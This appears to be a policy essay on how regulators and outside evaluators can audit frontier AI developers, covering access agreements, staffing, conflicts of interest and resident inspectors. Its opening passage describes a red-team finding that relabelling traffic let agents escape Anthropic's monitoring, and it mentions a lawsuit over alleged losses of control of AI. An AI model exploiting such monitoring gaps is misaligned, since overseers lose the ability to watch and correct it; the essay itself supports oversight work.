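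A developer that wants an audit to succeed can offer help that no official would know to request. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the system monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting altered the label, so the agents' work escaped monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours.

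An official with legal powers could have run the same tests, but would first have had to learn how the labels worked. An engineer who knows that an explanation may lead to a fine will probably explain less. METR's visit carried no risk of a fine, and Anthropic benefited directly from every flaw METR found.

Under an agreement, however, a company can choose what to show and when. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good results. They also note that a voluntary system exposes the companies that take part to legal and reputational risk while shielding those that refuse. Companies with the weakest safeguards have the most to lose from an audit, so agreements may work worst for the companies that most need one.

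Compelled inspection covers companies that would not agree to give access, and it lets the regulator keep asking about a subject after the answers become embarrassing. But the company may provide only what the demand specifies. That may be enough for a question with a definite answer, such as which models ran on a given night. Compulsion works less well for an open search for flaws nobody has thought of, because the auditor depends on engineers saying what worries them.

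Voluntary access can be uneven, as the Commission found in the spring of 2026, before its powers began. OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but Anthropic had made no such offer for Mythos after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected partners because of security concerns about the model's hacking ability, though it had let Britain's AI Security Institute test it.

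The institute relies on agreements with developers and has no power to demand a model. It probably got access partly because it had technical staff and a record of testing frontier models securely. The Commission's spokesperson, by contrast, could not yet say which EU body would receive OpenAI's model. A legal power would have strengthened the Commission's position with Anthropic, but the Commission would still have needed somewhere safe to run the tests and people able to run them.

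### Too few people

In late July 2026, the AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models employed 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Five members of the European Parliament had warned the Commission in a May letter that the Office's resources did not match the scale and complexity of its tasks.

Apollo is sending six people to examine four claims at one company. If the Commission put a team of that size into each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord, it would use all 36 members of the unit, leaving nobody to read the replies to its August requests for information.

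Private evaluators are short of people and time too. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that has campaigned for independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. SecureBio, which tests models' abilities in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra in five business days but had only four. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

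Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power and wants the law to require outside evaluations and set how extensive they must be. A longer legal minimum would help SecureBio do better work but would occupy its staff for longer on each evaluation. If the number of evaluators stayed the same, requiring 20 days for every model instead of four would multiply the demand on each evaluator's time by five.

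### Where a regulator can find experts

A regulator such as the Commission can appoint outside experts for an evaluation, but developers are hiring the same people. Because an expert's recent contracts with any provider count in judging independence, the Commission would have to weigh OpenAI's November agreements before appointing any of the four assessors, even to examine another company. It could still appoint them, but the developer could easily object that they aren't independent. By hiring most of the good evaluators, developers could unintentionally make it harder for regulators to use them.

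Some of the conflicts of interest go beyond a contract. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic had invested $1 million in it in 2025, according to The Information's reporting, as summarised in IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. Goodfire turned down the sale, which counts in favour of its independence. But its managers reportedly thought they could earn more by selling their technology to several developers, a plan that gives the company a reason to keep all of them happy.

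METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed, according to NPR, that free computing and access to unreleased models encourage it to stay on cordial terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people who work at these companies. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies. A rule that excluded everyone with such ties would leave very few qualified people.

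In Britain, Ofcom can choose the skilled person even though the company pays, whereas Anthropic both chose and pays Accenture. When the regulator chooses, the expert does not need to please the company to get the next contract, but may still hold back if they also want ordinary consulting work from it.

Borrowing engineers from developers is a third possibility. An engineer seconded from the company under examination would know its tools, but might remain loyal to it because they would be returning to a job there. One from a rival would be less loyal to the company but would learn its secrets. Either might own shares whose value depends on the result. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. This rule is sensible, but it could exclude many former employees until they sell their shares.

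Cooling-off periods can reduce the temptation to please a future employer. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar limits on evaluators joining the company they assessed or one of its rivals, which would also address developers' fear of losing secrets. But a year is a long time in AI, and a regulator will find it harder to hire engineers if it bars them from the best-paid jobs afterwards.

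### Inspectors who stay

Some industries have permanent on-site inspectors with legal powers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Federal rules require the operator to give them office space and unfettered access equivalent to that of regular plant employees, provided the inspectors follow the site's security and safety rules. This access is close to what Altman promised, but a nuclear operator can't narrow it by contract or ask the inspectors to leave.

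The main federal regulator of national banks likewise keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. By law, its examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They rarely need to, because a bank that expects to see the same examiners every week has good reason to answer ordinary questions properly. An examiner who knows the bank can also ask better questions than a visitor.

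The same arrangement at an AI developer would solve several of the problems described earlier. A resident inspector would know which model versions existed in March and where the logs were, and would notice if a team dismantled a test environment. Engineers could mention a worry to the inspector over lunch, though they would still need legal protection if the company objected.

Long contact can make inspectors sympathetic to the people they watch. Nuclear inspectors rotate between sites for this reason, but rotation is harder for an AI inspectorate because each developer builds its own tools. Inspectors can also find a problem and not do enough to get it fixed. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

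*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, an article published by GovAI, argues that supervision, which gives officials this kind of discretion, is justified only where no other form of regulation would work, where the goal matters more than the risk of giving officials discretion, and where supervisors could achieve that goal. It concludes that supervision of frontier developers meets these conditions.

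The case for the first condition is fairly strong, because fixed rules go out of date quickly when companies change their models and safeguards every few months. People who think the risks of frontier AI are exaggerated will dispute the second. The third is the most doubtful in practice. Almost any government could afford two inspectors at each large developer, but the inspectors would need to understand systems that the developer's own engineers increasingly leave to AI, and would need specialists to call on when something looked wrong.

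### A legal power in reserve

A regulator without enough staff for permanent inspection could let evaluators work by agreement and use its own powers only when the agreement fails. For example, if OpenAI withheld training records from Apollo, citing intellectual property, a regulator could demand those records without intervening in the rest of Apollo's work. OpenAI would then gain little by withholding the records and might let Apollo see them under existing confidentiality terms.

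This works only if the regulator hears about the refusal. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators first take serious concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to the government. They recommend including the first two steps in agreements now, but expect the third to be difficult while assessments remain voluntary. A law could remove that difficulty by protecting evaluators who report a serious unresolved danger, whatever their contract says.

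The reserve power also has to cover what the evaluators were examining. The Commission could credibly back up an agreement about a model on sale in Europe, but less credibly one about an unreleased model, because of the AI Act's research exemption. In the United States, where no federal agency has an express power to inspect models, a court case may be the nearest substitute. According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November over alleged losses of control of its AI. A lawsuit can force a company to disclose documents and testify under oath, but only after the alleged harm and only on matters relevant to the claims.

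Combining compelled access with access by agreement may take the least work when a regulator requests the full version of a report that evaluators have already written. A request under Article 91 could cover the 61-page report on OpenAI's monitoring or the private reports METR wrote for the four companies in its risk assessment. A few officials could read these reports in a week and learn things that would have taken them months to find themselves.

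If developers expect regulators to request every evaluation, they may stop commissioning frank reports. They may define the evaluators' task more narrowly or ask for the worst findings by word of mouth. Companies already have reason to worry about disclosure, because a US federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach at the bank. A regulator could reduce this risk by requesting full reports only after a serious incident or an unresolved warning, and by promising not to fine a company for a flaw that its evaluators found and it promptly fixed.
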